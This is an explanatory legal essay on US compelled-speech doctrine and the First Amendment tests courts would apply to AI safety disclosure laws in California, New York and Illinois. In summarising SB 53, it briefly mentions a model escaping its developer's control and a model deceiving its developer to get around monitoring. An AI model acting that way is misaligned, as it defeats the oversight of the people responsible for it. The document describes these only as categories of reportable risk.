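# Compelled-Speech Doctrine and the Future of AI Disclosure Laws

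## How American courts review laws that make companies speak

Compelled-speech doctrine limits the government's power to make people and companies say things. It comes from the First Amendment, which forbids federal and state governments to abridge the freedom of speech. The leading early cases involved schoolchildren and a driver, but companies now use it to challenge mandatory product warnings, mandatory climate reports and, most recently, laws on artificial intelligence.

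Those AI laws work largely through compelled disclosure, a legal duty to give information to the public or a government body. California's SB 53, for example, requires developers of the most capable models to publish safety frameworks and disclose how they assess and reduce risk (Sokhansanj and Arnold 2026, *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*). A more direct law might order an AI company to publish what it thinks its model could do, such as whether the model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. Whether a state may require this depends on which of three tests a court applies, and judges disagree about how to choose among them.

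### Why the First Amendment limits compulsion

In January 1942 the West Virginia Board of Education ordered public-school pupils to salute the flag while reciting the Pledge of Allegiance. Schools could expel children who refused, and their parents risked a $50 fine and 30 days in jail, according to the First Amendment encyclopedia of Middle Tennessee State University. Jehovah's Witnesses sued because they regard the flag as an image that the Book of Exodus forbids them to bow to. In *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court sided with them, six to three, overturning its decision three years earlier to uphold a similar rule.

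Justice Robert Jackson reasoned from the law of censorship. Officials could suppress an opinion only if it created a clear and present danger, and a child who stays silent during a flag ceremony creates none. Jackson thought that forcing someone to affirm a belief needs even more urgent grounds than silencing him, because a Constitution that protects a person's right to speak his mind can hardly let officials make him say what he does not believe. No official, he wrote, can "prescribe what shall be orthodox in politics, nationalism, religion, or other matters of opinion". He had no objection to lessons about the flag, but he held that the state could not make pupils declare a belief in it. Justice Felix Frankfurter dissented, arguing that judges should ask only whether reasonable legislators could have passed the law, and that judges who go further turn themselves into a "super-legislature".

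*Wooley v. Maynard* (1977) extended the principle from reciting a message to displaying one. New Hampshire stamped "Live Free or Die" on the license plates of private cars and made it a crime to cover the words. George Maynard, also a Jehovah's Witness, taped over them because he believed life is more precious than freedom. The state charged him three times in five weeks, and a judge sent him to jail for 15 days after he refused to pay the fines. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects "the right to refrain from speaking at all", and that New Hampshire could not use a family's car as a "mobile billboard" for its ideology.

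The state argued that the motto helped police recognize passenger cars, but the pattern of letters and numbers on the plates already did that. The state also wanted to promote state pride, but the majority held that an interest in spreading an ideology cannot outweigh a citizen's right not to carry it. Justice William Rehnquist, in dissent, thought the majority had applied *Barnette* too broadly. He argued that the state had not made the Maynards assert that the motto was true, just as an atheist does not affirm "In God We Trust" by spending a dollar.

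Neither case involved a business or a statement of fact, but the idea of a "liberty of silence" began with a business duty, before *Barnette*. In 1894 the Georgia Supreme Court struck down a law that made employers give dismissed workers a letter explaining the dismissal. According to Volokh (2018), in *The Law of Compelled Speech*, this was the first state statute struck down on free-speech grounds. Volokh finds two objections to compulsion in the later cases. An order to include something in a newspaper, a parade or a fundraising pitch changes what the speaker is saying, so it restricts speech as well as compelling it. An order to make a free-standing statement doesn't restrict speech, but it may intrude on the speaker's autonomy. Volokh suspects that free-standing orders may be largely permissible when they demand only facts, though he thinks the doctrine leaves even tax returns and census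 answers uncertain. A developer's annual safety report looks more like a free-standing statement than like an insertion in a newspaper.

### Commercial speech

Courts usually treat a law that requires a speaker to say something specific as content-based, meaning that it regulates what is said rather than when, where or how loudly. Content-based laws face strict scrutiny by default. This is the hardest test, and it requires the government to have a compelling reason for the law and no less restrictive option. Courts apply less demanding tests to commercial speech, so the government can require an ingredients list on a jar without meeting that standard.

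The U.S. Supreme Court has used more than one definition of commercial speech. In *Central Hudson Gas & Electric Corporation v. Public Service Commission* (1980), it described commercial speech both as "expression related solely to the economic interests of the speaker and its audience" and as "speech proposing a commercial transaction". Justice John Paul Stevens objected that the first definition would cover a labor leader's call to strike and an economist's dissertation on the money supply, and he suspected that the second was a little too narrow. A workable definition between the two is speech that proposes a commercial transaction or closely concerns one.

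Commercial speech had no constitutional protection before 1976. Post (2015), in *Compelled Commercial Speech*, explains why the Supreme Court then gave it some protection, but less than political speech. Judges protect political speech because speakers have a right to take part in forming public opinion, but they protect advertising because it informs listeners. Forcing a citizen to make a political statement therefore damages what the First Amendment protects, while requiring a seller to disclose a true fact gives buyers more of the information that earned advertising its protection. *Central Hudson* also gives two practical reasons for the lower protection: sellers know their own products and can check what they say about them, and the profit motive makes sellers hard to deter from speaking.

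### The three tests

Courts apply strict scrutiny to most compelled speech outside commerce, and few laws survive it. The government must prove that it has a compelling interest and that the law is narrowly tailored to that interest, which in practice means that no less restrictive measure would work. In *Wooley*, New Hampshire argued that requiring the state motto on license plates helped police identify passenger cars. The Supreme Court rejected that defense because the letters and numbers on the plates already identified them.

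Intermediate scrutiny, the test for commercial speech, came out of a fuel shortage. In December 1973 New York's Public Service Commission ordered electric utilities to stop advertising that promoted the use of electricity, because the state lacked the fuel to meet that winter's demand. The shortage eased, the Commission kept the ban as a conservation measure, and Central Hudson Gas & Electric challenged it. The U.S. Supreme Court set out four steps:

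1. The speech must concern lawful activity and must not mislead. Otherwise the First Amendment does not protect it.
2. The government must have a substantial interest.
3. The rule must directly advance that interest.
4. The rule must be no more extensive than necessary.

Conservation was clearly a substantial interest, and the ban directly advanced it, since the company would probably not have fought for advertisements that didn't increase electricity sales. But the ban failed at the last step because it also covered advertisements for heat pumps and other equipment that might save energy. The justices suggested that the Commission might take the milder step of requiring utilities to state in their advertisements how efficient and expensive the service was.

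In *Central Hudson*, the U.S. Supreme Court treated disclosure as a less restrictive alternative to a ban, and five years later it gave disclosure requirements their own, more lenient test. Philip Zauderer, a lawyer in Columbus, Ohio, had advertised in 36 newspapers for women injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, and gained 106 clients. He included a drawing of the device and promised that clients who recovered nothing would owe no legal fees. He did not mention that they might still owe court costs, which most non-lawyers do not distinguish from fees. Ohio reprimanded him for the drawing, for the legal advice in the text and for the omission. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel of the Supreme Court of Ohio* (1985), the Court held that Ohio could punish the omission but not the accurate drawing or advice.

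The disclosure duty was reviewed more leniently because Ohio had demanded only "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about the terms of Zauderer's services, and the justices thought an advertiser's interest in withholding such facts "minimal". Under what lawyers now call Zauderer review, the information must be purely factual and uncontroversial, and the duty to disclose it must be reasonably related to the state's interest and neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome. The test is lenient largely because Ohio did not have to survey the public to prove that people confuse fees with costs, and Zauderer could not win by proposing a less restrictive rule. Justice Byron White's majority opinion distinguished *Barnette* and *Wooley* because Ohio had prescribed orthodoxy only "in commercial advertising". Justice William Brennan accepted the standard, with qualifications, but thought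 Ohio had described the missing disclosure too vaguely to punish anyone for omitting it.

### One duty under three tests

A simple disclosure law might require every AI company to publish how much electricity its product uses. The state's goals would be to let customers compare products and to reduce consumption through publicity.

Under Zauderer review, the state should win easily if the test covers more than misleading advertisements. A meter reading is a fact, and people who argue about data centers don't dispute it. The company already has electricity bills, and customers can plausibly use the figure.

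Under intermediate scrutiny the state probably still wins, but it has to bring evidence. *Central Hudson* itself recognized energy conservation as a substantial interest. It is harder to show that publication directly advances that interest. On November 9, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, refused to block a California requirement that large companies report the emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) notes that the judges credited studies in which mandatory reporting was associated with emissions cuts of about 7% to 8%. A state without such studies would have a weaker case.

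Under strict scrutiny the state probably loses. The company can propose milder options, such as having the state estimate electricity use itself, reward voluntary reporting or cap consumption, and the state must show why none of them would work. In the same November ruling, the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a duty to report emissions elsewhere in a company's supply chain and found that the duty probably fails. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that one reason was that California could produce its own estimates. The business groups had suggested the same alternative to the duty to report a company's own emissions, but WilmerHale records that the judges rejected it there, under a less demanding test. The choice of test may not fully explain the different results, because supply-chain figures depend on data that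 other firms hold.

A company's opinion of what its model could do is harder to classify than a meter reading. In *First Amendment Tech Transparency Roadmap*, a guide for the Center for Democracy & Technology, Branum (2025) expects courts to apply Zauderer review to a notice that a chatbot's answers come from AI and may contain errors. Branum doubts that Zauderer would cover a duty to declare that AI may pose existential risks to humanity, because companies may disagree with the message. A forecast of one model's abilities falls somewhere between these two examples, because it rests on test results but someone has to judge what they mean.

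Some disclosures may avoid all three tests. Branum argues that if a state required data centers to run on at least half renewable power, a duty to document compliance would need only a rational link to a legitimate aim, because the documentation would merely support a rule about conduct. But the Congressional Research Service warns in *Assessing Commercial Disclosure* (2019) that courts find it hard to tell speech from conduct and that the Supreme Court has not often upheld laws on this ground.

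### How courts choose the test

A court must first decide whether a disclosure is commercial speech. If it is not, the court normally applies strict scrutiny. If it is, the court must then choose between Zauderer review and intermediate scrutiny. Sokhansanj and Arnold argue that both questions have become less settled.

Courts and litigants disagree about whether corporate reports count as commercial speech, because most of them, such as safety frameworks, are not advertisements. Post notes that when manufacturers fought a federal rule on reporting minerals that finance war in the Congo, all the parties classified reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission as commercial speech, although the reports proposed no sale. Some judges want a closer link to a transaction. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made social media companies report how they handle hate speech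 and misinformation. The trial court had let the law stand under Zauderer, but the appeals judges, as Sokhansanj and Arnold recount, decided that the reports were not commercial speech and applied strict scrutiny.

Courts disagree about which disclosure duties qualify for the lenient test in Zauderer, which protects those "reasonably related to the State's interest in preventing deception of consumers". On a narrow reading, the test covers only duties that correct misleading advertising. A panel of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., read it that way in the minerals case in 2014. The Washington Legal Foundation (2025), a free-market legal group, wants the Supreme Court to confine Zauderer to deceptive advertising or overrule it, and adds that states could easily meet the ordinary burden wherever the risk of fraud is real. On a broad reading, preventing deception was simply Ohio's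 interest in that case, and other interests can also justify disclosure. Courts have applied the test to warnings about cigarettes, sugar and phone radiation and to labels showing where meat comes from, and Sokhansanj and Arnold call the narrow reading a minority position.

The broad reading fits the reasons in the *Zauderer* opinion better. A seller's interest in hiding a fact about a product is no greater when the state requires disclosure to protect health than when it does so to prevent deception. But the facts of the Ohio case give the narrow reading some support. Zauderer had to disclose more only because he chose to advertise, and the disclosure completed a statement he had already made. A law that requires every developer to publish a report, whether or not it advertises, goes well beyond that. Even on the broad reading, a company can argue that a required disclosure is not "uncontroversial",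 a requirement the Supreme Court strengthened in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), a case about notices in pregnancy centers that oppose abortion.

Some judges start with intermediate scrutiny. If the law survives that, they don't need to decide how far Zauderer reaches. The Ninth Circuit took this approach with California's emissions reporting requirements.

Frankfurter's complaint about judges acting as a super-legislature recurs throughout this area of law, and in business cases people make it by invoking *Lochner v. New York* (1905). In that case the Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours because it interfered with the freedom of employers and workers to make contracts. The Court abandoned that approach in the 1930s, and critics of today's business speech claims accuse courts of reviving it through the First Amendment.

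### What an early ruling decides

Most of the recent rulings on these questions come early in a lawsuit, when a company or trade group asks for a preliminary injunction, an order that pauses a law while the case goes on. The judge mainly considers who is likely to win and does not decide the case. Stempel (2026), in *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*, accurately reported that the November ruling blocked parts of two statutes, but as Morrison Foerster points out, both sides can still try to prove their case in the trial court.

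Many of these suits are also facial challenges, which attack a law as invalid in general, not just as applied to the party suing. They are usually harder to win, because a law with many lawful applications can survive a few unlawful ones.

When a court finds fault with one provision of a law, it must also decide whether the rest can stand without it, a question called severability. The Ninth Circuit left that question to the trial court. California's requirement that companies report their own emissions passed intermediate scrutiny, but it could still be struck down along with the supply-chain requirement if the trial court finds that the two can't be separated.

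## What American law makes AI developers disclose

California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws for the most capable AI models. These laws require companies to publish safety plans, summarize risk assessments and report serious incidents, but none sets a level of danger above which a company may not release a model. California's legislature passed a stricter bill in 2024, but the governor vetoed it, and lawmakers turned to disclosure.

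### How disclosure became the main approach

The vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have regulated how companies build and release large models. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), developers would have had to adopt safety protocols before training a model and be able to shut it down. Before release, they would have had to assess the model's risks and add safeguards, subject to outside audits, and they could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* puts the fines at up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for repeat violations.

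Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. His main objection, in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

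That month Newsom asked the academic and policy leaders Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Chayes to prepare a report on how the state should govern AI. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, took no position on particular bills but recommended that the state "trust but verify" by having developers, who know the most about their own models, publish what they know and letting outsiders check it. At the time developers published little. In a 2024 index of 14 major developers, the average transparency score was 34% for training data, 31% for measures to reduce risk and 15% for the effects of models after release.

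Bommasani and colleagues also thought the information should often go to the public, because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice harm from a technology. Some of it might suit only a government agency or a trusted auditor. They warned that disclosure alone is often not enough, partly because developers do not fully understand the risks of their own models.

Newsom signed SB 53, the successor to SB 1047, exactly a year after he vetoed the earlier bill. SB 53 also covers only the largest models, which had been his main objection to SB 1047, but it imposes different duties. The Assembly committee described it as a "light-touch approach" that set no particular standards for safety plans, and legislators loosened its requirements further before passing it. The July 2025 draft would have required developers to publish their assessments of risks from using models inside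 the company, and to explain any decision to release a model despite a catastrophic risk. Under the final law, developers send the internal assessments to a state office in confidence and do not have to explain such releases. Legislators also dropped the annual outside audits that the committee had proposed to start in 2030.

### California's SB 53

The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Most duties apply only to large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

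The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. Risks to jobs, privacy or elections do not count unless they lead to harm of that kind.

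A large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which the company considers a model's capabilities dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside evaluators, and how it protects model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days.

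Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model. Smaller companies must disclose little more than the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement and the other steps they took under their framework. They can put all this in the "system card" that companies already publish with new models.

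Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Most kinds of critical incident involve actual harm, such as a loss of control that injures someone. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

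Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from large developers. Smaller developers must also publish reports and disclose incidents, but they don't face these penalties.

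### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature first passed a tougher bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. It would have banned releasing models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025, only after negotiating an amendment. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) report in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that she signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, and that the act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

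The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the original text with one much closer to California's and dropped the ban on dangerous releases. The thresholds, the definition of catastrophic risk, the ten framework topics and the contents of transparency reports now match SB 53 almost word for word. New York requires companies to describe "in detail" how they "handle" each topic, while California requires them to describe how they "approach" it, but Gluck thinks the change of verb may make no practical difference.

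The larger differences concern incidents and supervision. A developer in New York must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, so it may have to report before it is sure. Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Large developers must also register with that office, naming their major owners and contacts, and pay a share of its costs. They may not develop or operate a frontier model in New York without a current registration. Registration is the closest thing in the act to a license, but a company gets it by filing information and paying, regardless of what its model can do. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

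New York's office can also write rules and may consider new reporting or publication duties, so the required disclosures could grow without another legislative vote. Both California and New York declared the provisions of their laws severable.

Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says it uses the same core template as the other two laws. The act has the same 72-hour deadline, registration requirement and maximum penalties as New York's law, and developers must send incident reports to both the state emergency agency and the attorney general. The registration requirement takes effect on January 1, 2027, and developers must publish a framework starting a year later.

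The main addition is an annual independent audit, also from January 1, 2028. A large developer must hire an outside auditor with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models and give it access to unredacted documents. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the findings. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's framework and disclosure rules, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

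Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) treats the audit as a step from transparency to independent verification, which Bommasani and colleagues had also recommended. But the auditor checks only whether a company followed the rules and its own framework, so a company with a weak framework and a dangerous model could still pass.

### What kind of information, and who receives it

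The table sorts the duties in the three laws by what a developer must disclose and to whom. Each duty applies in all three states unless a specific state is listed.

| Content | Published | Sent to a state office |
|---|---|---|
| **Fact about the system or company** | Release date, languages and types of output; extent of outside evaluators' involvement | Ownership and contact details (New York and Illinois) |
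| **Description of the company's own policy** | Frontier AI framework, with a justification for material changes; intended uses and restrictions on use; steps taken under the framework | None |
| **Judgment or forecast of risk** | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results; auditor's findings on compliance and internal controls (Illinois) | Summaries of assessments of risk from internal use |
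| **Incident report** | None from the developer | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days (California) or 72 hours (New York and Illinois) |

The state offices keep incident reports and internal-use summaries confidential, and all three laws exempt them from public-records requests, though officials may share incident reports with other parts of government. Registration statements in New York and Illinois do not have the same exemption, and both states will publish a list of registered developers.

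Some documents fit more than one row. A framework mostly describes what a company does, but setting a threshold for dangerous capabilities also involves a judgment about danger. The date and short description in an incident report are facts, but the report must also explain why the incident qualifies as critical. For a deceptive model, that means judging whether catastrophic risk has increased.

The published risk summaries come closest to a compelled opinion, but the laws leave much of their content to the company. The summaries cover assessments that the company did under its own framework, and Gluck notes that neither California nor New York requires a specific test. No state prescribes a conclusion or wording. A developer that finds no catastrophic risk can publish that finding, as long as it is not materially misleading.

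### The federal bill

On March 26, 2026, Representatives Don Beyer, Mike Lawler and Sara Jacobs introduced a federal disclosure bill, the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026*. It would have the Federal Trade Commission write rules requiring companies to disclose information to the Commission and the public. Much of that information would be factual, including the computing power used and the sources and composition of training data. California's AB 2013 already requires some disclosure about training data. Companies would also have to describe a model's foreseen risks and report its scores on standard tests, including tests of how it handles questions about medicine, weapons and elections.

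The bill would apply more broadly than the state laws because it covers any model with more than 10 million monthly users, regardless of how much computing power was used to train it. It exempts fully open-source models. Its redaction clause protects security and public safety but, unlike the state laws, does not mention trade secrets.

Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* reports that companies have asked for one federal rule in place of several state ones, and that the White House has proposed a national framework that would override state laws. As of August 30, 2026, LegiScan's *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) listed no action on that bill after its referral to a House committee on the day it was introduced.

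### What lawmakers expect disclosure to do

In the opening findings of SB 53, California's legislators said one of their aims was to inform the public, since they thought access to information about what frontier models can do would increase trust. Bommasani and colleagues expected publicity to affect companies too, because customers and critics could see which ones fell short of good practice. But the public will not see the incident reports or the assessments of internal use, because the legislators thought releasing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

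Another aim was to make voluntary promises enforceable. The major developers were already publishing safety frameworks, but the legislature found that their reporting was not consistent or sufficient. Under all three laws, a large developer must comply with its own framework, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if it doesn't. This lets a state enforce safety rules without writing them, which is useful when the technology changes faster than statutes do. It also gives companies a reason to promise less, and a company can change an inconvenient promise if it publishes a justification. The fines are unlikely to affect these decisions much, because $1 million is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of even the smallest company that could be fined.

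Lawmakers also wanted evidence for later rules. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review each year whether the law still covers the right models and companies. The legislators acknowledged that smaller developers may also need regulation in the future. California's emergency officials must report anonymized information about incidents to the legislature and governor every year. New York and Illinois require similar reports, with recommendations for changing the law. California's reports begin on January 1, 2027, New York's a year later, and Illinois's in 2029.

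## The Supreme Court's widening of speech protection for business since 2011

By the time state lawmakers turned to disclosure laws for AI, the U.S. Supreme Court had spent more than a decade making it easier for businesses to challenge regulation on free-speech grounds. The Court counted more kinds of activity as speech, treated more rules as content-based, and narrowed the lenient *Zauderer* test for compelled disclosures. The last change helps companies most when they challenge a disclosure requirement. But the Court has also ruled for the government in several recent speech cases.

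### Prescription records

When a pharmacy fills a prescription, it records which doctor wrote it. Many pharmacies sell those records to data firms, which work out what each doctor tends to prescribe and lease the results to drug manufacturers. The manufacturers' sales representatives use the results to tailor their pitches for brand-name drugs. In 2007 Vermont barred pharmacies from selling the records for marketing, and manufacturers from using them that way, unless the doctor consented. Health researchers could still get the records.

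In *Sorrell v. IMS Health Inc.* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court voted six to three to strike down a Vermont law on drug marketing. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for the majority that the law singled out one kind of message, marketing, and one set of speakers, drug manufacturers. The legislature had hurt the state's case by declaring in its findings that the goals of marketing programs often conflict with those of the state. Kennedy accepted that Vermont could try to lower the cost of medicine, but not by making truthful sales pitches less persuasive.

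Vermont had also argued that selling data is conduct, not speech. A federal appeals court had agreed in a similar case from New Hampshire, comparing the records to beef jerky. Kennedy replied that creating and sharing information is speech, and he saw "a strong argument" that prescription records qualify. But he did not decide the point, because he thought the law would fail even if the records were a mere commodity. He also thought it would fail under the ordinary test for commercial speech, so he did not need to decide whether a stricter one applied. In the *Cato Supreme Court Review* essay *Sorrell v. IMS Health*, the chief counsel of the Washington Legal Foundation complained that Kennedy had called for "heightened" scrutiny without making clear what that meant.

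Kennedy left room for ordinary regulation. A ban on racial discrimination in hiring, for example, can force an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign, because the burden on speech is incidental to a rule about conduct. He also addressed the comparison with *Lochner*, which Justice Stephen Breyer raised in dissent. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes had objected in *Lochner* that the Constitution does not enact *Social Statics*, Herbert Spencer's defense of laissez-faire. Kennedy quoted that line and added that the Constitution does enact the First Amendment.

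*Sorrell* was about a restriction on speech. Vermont's original act had also required sales representatives to tell doctors about alternative treatments, but the legislature repealed that duty, so the justices did not rule on it. The decision still matters for disclosure laws because, if facts and figures are speech, a state cannot easily argue that a duty to hand over data compels no speech.

### Road signs

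The next change came from a dispute over signs in Gilbert, Arizona. The town let residents display ideological signs of up to 20 square feet indefinitely, but it limited signs giving directions to an event to six square feet and barred putting them up more than 12 hours beforehand. A small church with no building of its own used such signs for its Sunday services, and the town cited it twice for breaking the rules.

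All nine justices sided with a church that challenged a town's sign code in *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015). Justice Clarence Thomas's majority opinion defined a content-based rule as one that applies to speech "because of the topic discussed or the idea or message expressed". Any such rule faces strict scrutiny, even if the government did not intend to suppress anyone's views. Gilbert probably did not care what the church believed, but its size limits depended on what a sign said.

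Taken literally, that definition covers many rules. In 2022, the Court read it more narrowly, holding that strict scrutiny did not apply to Austin, Texas's restrictions on signs advertising businesses located elsewhere. According to Carlton Fields' *Top 10 First Amendment Cases of the Supreme Court*, the three dissenters argued that the majority had retreated from the bright-line test in *Reed*.

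### Clinic notices

The Court's most important recent decision on compelled disclosure is *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*), from 2018. California had passed a law aimed at crisis pregnancy centers, which offer some free services to pregnant women and try to discourage them from having abortions. The notice the law required depended on whether a center had a medical license.

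Licensed centers had to tell clients that California offered free or low-cost contraception, prenatal care and abortion, and give a phone number. Unlicensed centers had to state that they had no state license as a medical facility and no licensed medical provider on hand. That notice had to appear at the entrance in at least 48-point type, and in every advertisement. In some counties, a center had to print its notice in 13 languages.

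The justices found, by five votes to four, that both notices probably violated the First Amendment. They reasoned from *Reed* that a law dictating a message is content-based, so strict scrutiny applies unless the state can point to an exception. California first proposed an exception for "professional speech", a category that several appeals courts had invented for people who give personalized advice under a state license. Thomas, again writing for the majority, refused to recognize the category because a state could then weaken anyone's speech rights by requiring a license.

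*Zauderer* was the other possible exception, but Thomas held that it did not cover the licensed notice because the notice described the state's services rather than the clinic's own, and because it mentioned abortion, which he called "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". California's statement was accurate, so a true statement can fall outside the lenient test because of its subject. The opinion does not make clear whether a controversial subject alone would exclude a statement about the clinic's own services.

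Thomas then found that the licensed notice would fail even intermediate scrutiny. California said it wanted low-income women to know about its programs, but it had exempted most of the state's nearly 1,000 community clinics, which served more than 5.6 million patients. It could also have advertised the programs itself. The state replied that it had tried advertising and that many eligible women still hadn't enrolled, but it offered no evidence. Thomas added that a weak response to a campaign would not prove that advertising was inadequate.

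The unlicensed notice was closer to an ordinary consumer disclosure, since it stated a fact about the center itself. Thomas rejected it even assuming that *Zauderer* applied. He held that the state must prove a disclosure addresses a harm that is "potentially real not purely hypothetical", and California had denied at oral argument that women were mistaking the centers for something else. He also found the notice too burdensome. A billboard reading "Choose Life" would have needed a 29-word government statement beside it, in as many as 13 languages. The law also applied to a center that offered pregnancy tests but not to one across the street that offered over-the-counter contraceptives.

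These passages made it harder for disclosure laws to pass *Zauderer* review. Ohio had won in 1985 without a survey, but after *NIFLA* a state needs at least some evidence of a real problem. That could make it harder for a legislature to justify disclosure laws aimed at AI catastrophes that have not happened, although a "potentially real" harm need not have occurred already.

In reply to Breyer's dissent, the majority also said that it did not question "health and safety warnings long considered permissible" or purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products. The words "long considered permissible" protect cigarette warnings better than anything a legislature might require of an AI company, so a new AI disclosure would have to qualify as purely factual and uncontroversial.

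### Union fees, wedding websites and social media feeds

The day after *NIFLA*, the Court decided *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018). Illinois let public-employee unions charge non-members a fee for bargaining on their behalf. Mark Janus, a child-support specialist who disagreed with his union's positions, paid about $45 a month. The Court held, five to four, that states and public-sector unions cannot take such fees from employees who have not agreed to pay, overruling a 1977 precedent. The majority treated bargaining with a government as speech on public issues, and paying for it as supporting that speech. Justice Elena Kagan's dissent accused the majority of "weaponizing the First Amendment", and the *Michigan Law Review* article *Reclaiming Access to Truth in Reproductive Healthcare* later used the phrase to criticize *NIFLA*.

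In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Court ruled six to three for Lorie Smith, who ran a web design business in Colorado. She wanted to make wedding websites, but not for same-sex couples, and feared that the state's anti-discrimination law would force her to. The Court reasoned that each site would be her own expression, even if she sold it. Colorado had already conceded much of the case by agreeing that the websites would be expressive and that Smith would gladly serve gay customers who wanted other kinds of work. The decision helps companies that sell customized expression, but it did not address whether a state can require a business to state facts about its product.

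In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), trade groups challenged Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large social media platforms remove or demote posts. Justice Kagan wrote for the majority that a platform exercises editorial judgment when it chooses and arranges other people's posts in a feed. But the Court didn't decide whether either law was valid. It sent both cases back because the lower courts had focused on products such as Facebook's News Feed and had not considered how the laws affected direct messages, online marketplaces or payment services.

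In *Moody*, the Court also explained how to decide a facial challenge under the First Amendment. A court must determine everything the law covers and which applications are unconstitutional. The challenge succeeds only if those applications substantially outweigh the constitutional ones. A company challenging a whole reporting statute must therefore address the provisions that are easy to defend, such as a duty to state a release date, as well as the difficult ones, unless it challenges each provision separately.

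Both states also required platforms to explain individual decisions to remove posts. Kagan told the lower courts to ask whether having to provide those explanations would unduly burden the platforms' expression, citing *Zauderer*. That suggests she did not think *Zauderer* is limited to deceptive advertisements. Thomas wrote separately that the Court should reconsider *Zauderer*.

### Rulings for the government

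Less than three weeks before *Moody*, all nine justices upheld a content-based rule in *Vidal v. Elster* (2024). Steve Elster could sell T-shirts reading "Trump too small" without a trademark, but he wanted to register the phrase, and federal law bars registering a living person's name without consent. The rule depends on a mark's content, so under a literal reading of *Reed* it should have faced strict scrutiny. The majority declined to apply heightened scrutiny because trademark law had always drawn such distinctions and had coexisted with the First Amendment.

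In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Court unanimously upheld a law that would cut the app off from American app stores and hosting companies unless its Chinese parent sold it. The justices assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. They used intermediate scrutiny because Congress was worried about China collecting data on some 170 million American users, regardless of what those users posted. The justices thought that TikTok's ownership and the scale of its data collection justified treating it differently, even though the law singled out a speaker by name, which might have seemed unconstitutional after *Sorrell*.

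In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Court upheld, six to three, a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to check visitors' ages. Carlton Fields' *Top First Amendment Cases of the 2024-2025 Supreme Court Term* notes that this was the first time the Court applied intermediate rather than strict scrutiny to a law limiting children's access to online pornography. Benesch's *Supreme Court 2025* (2026) concluded from *TikTok* and *Paxton* that First Amendment challenges are now harder for online businesses to bring.

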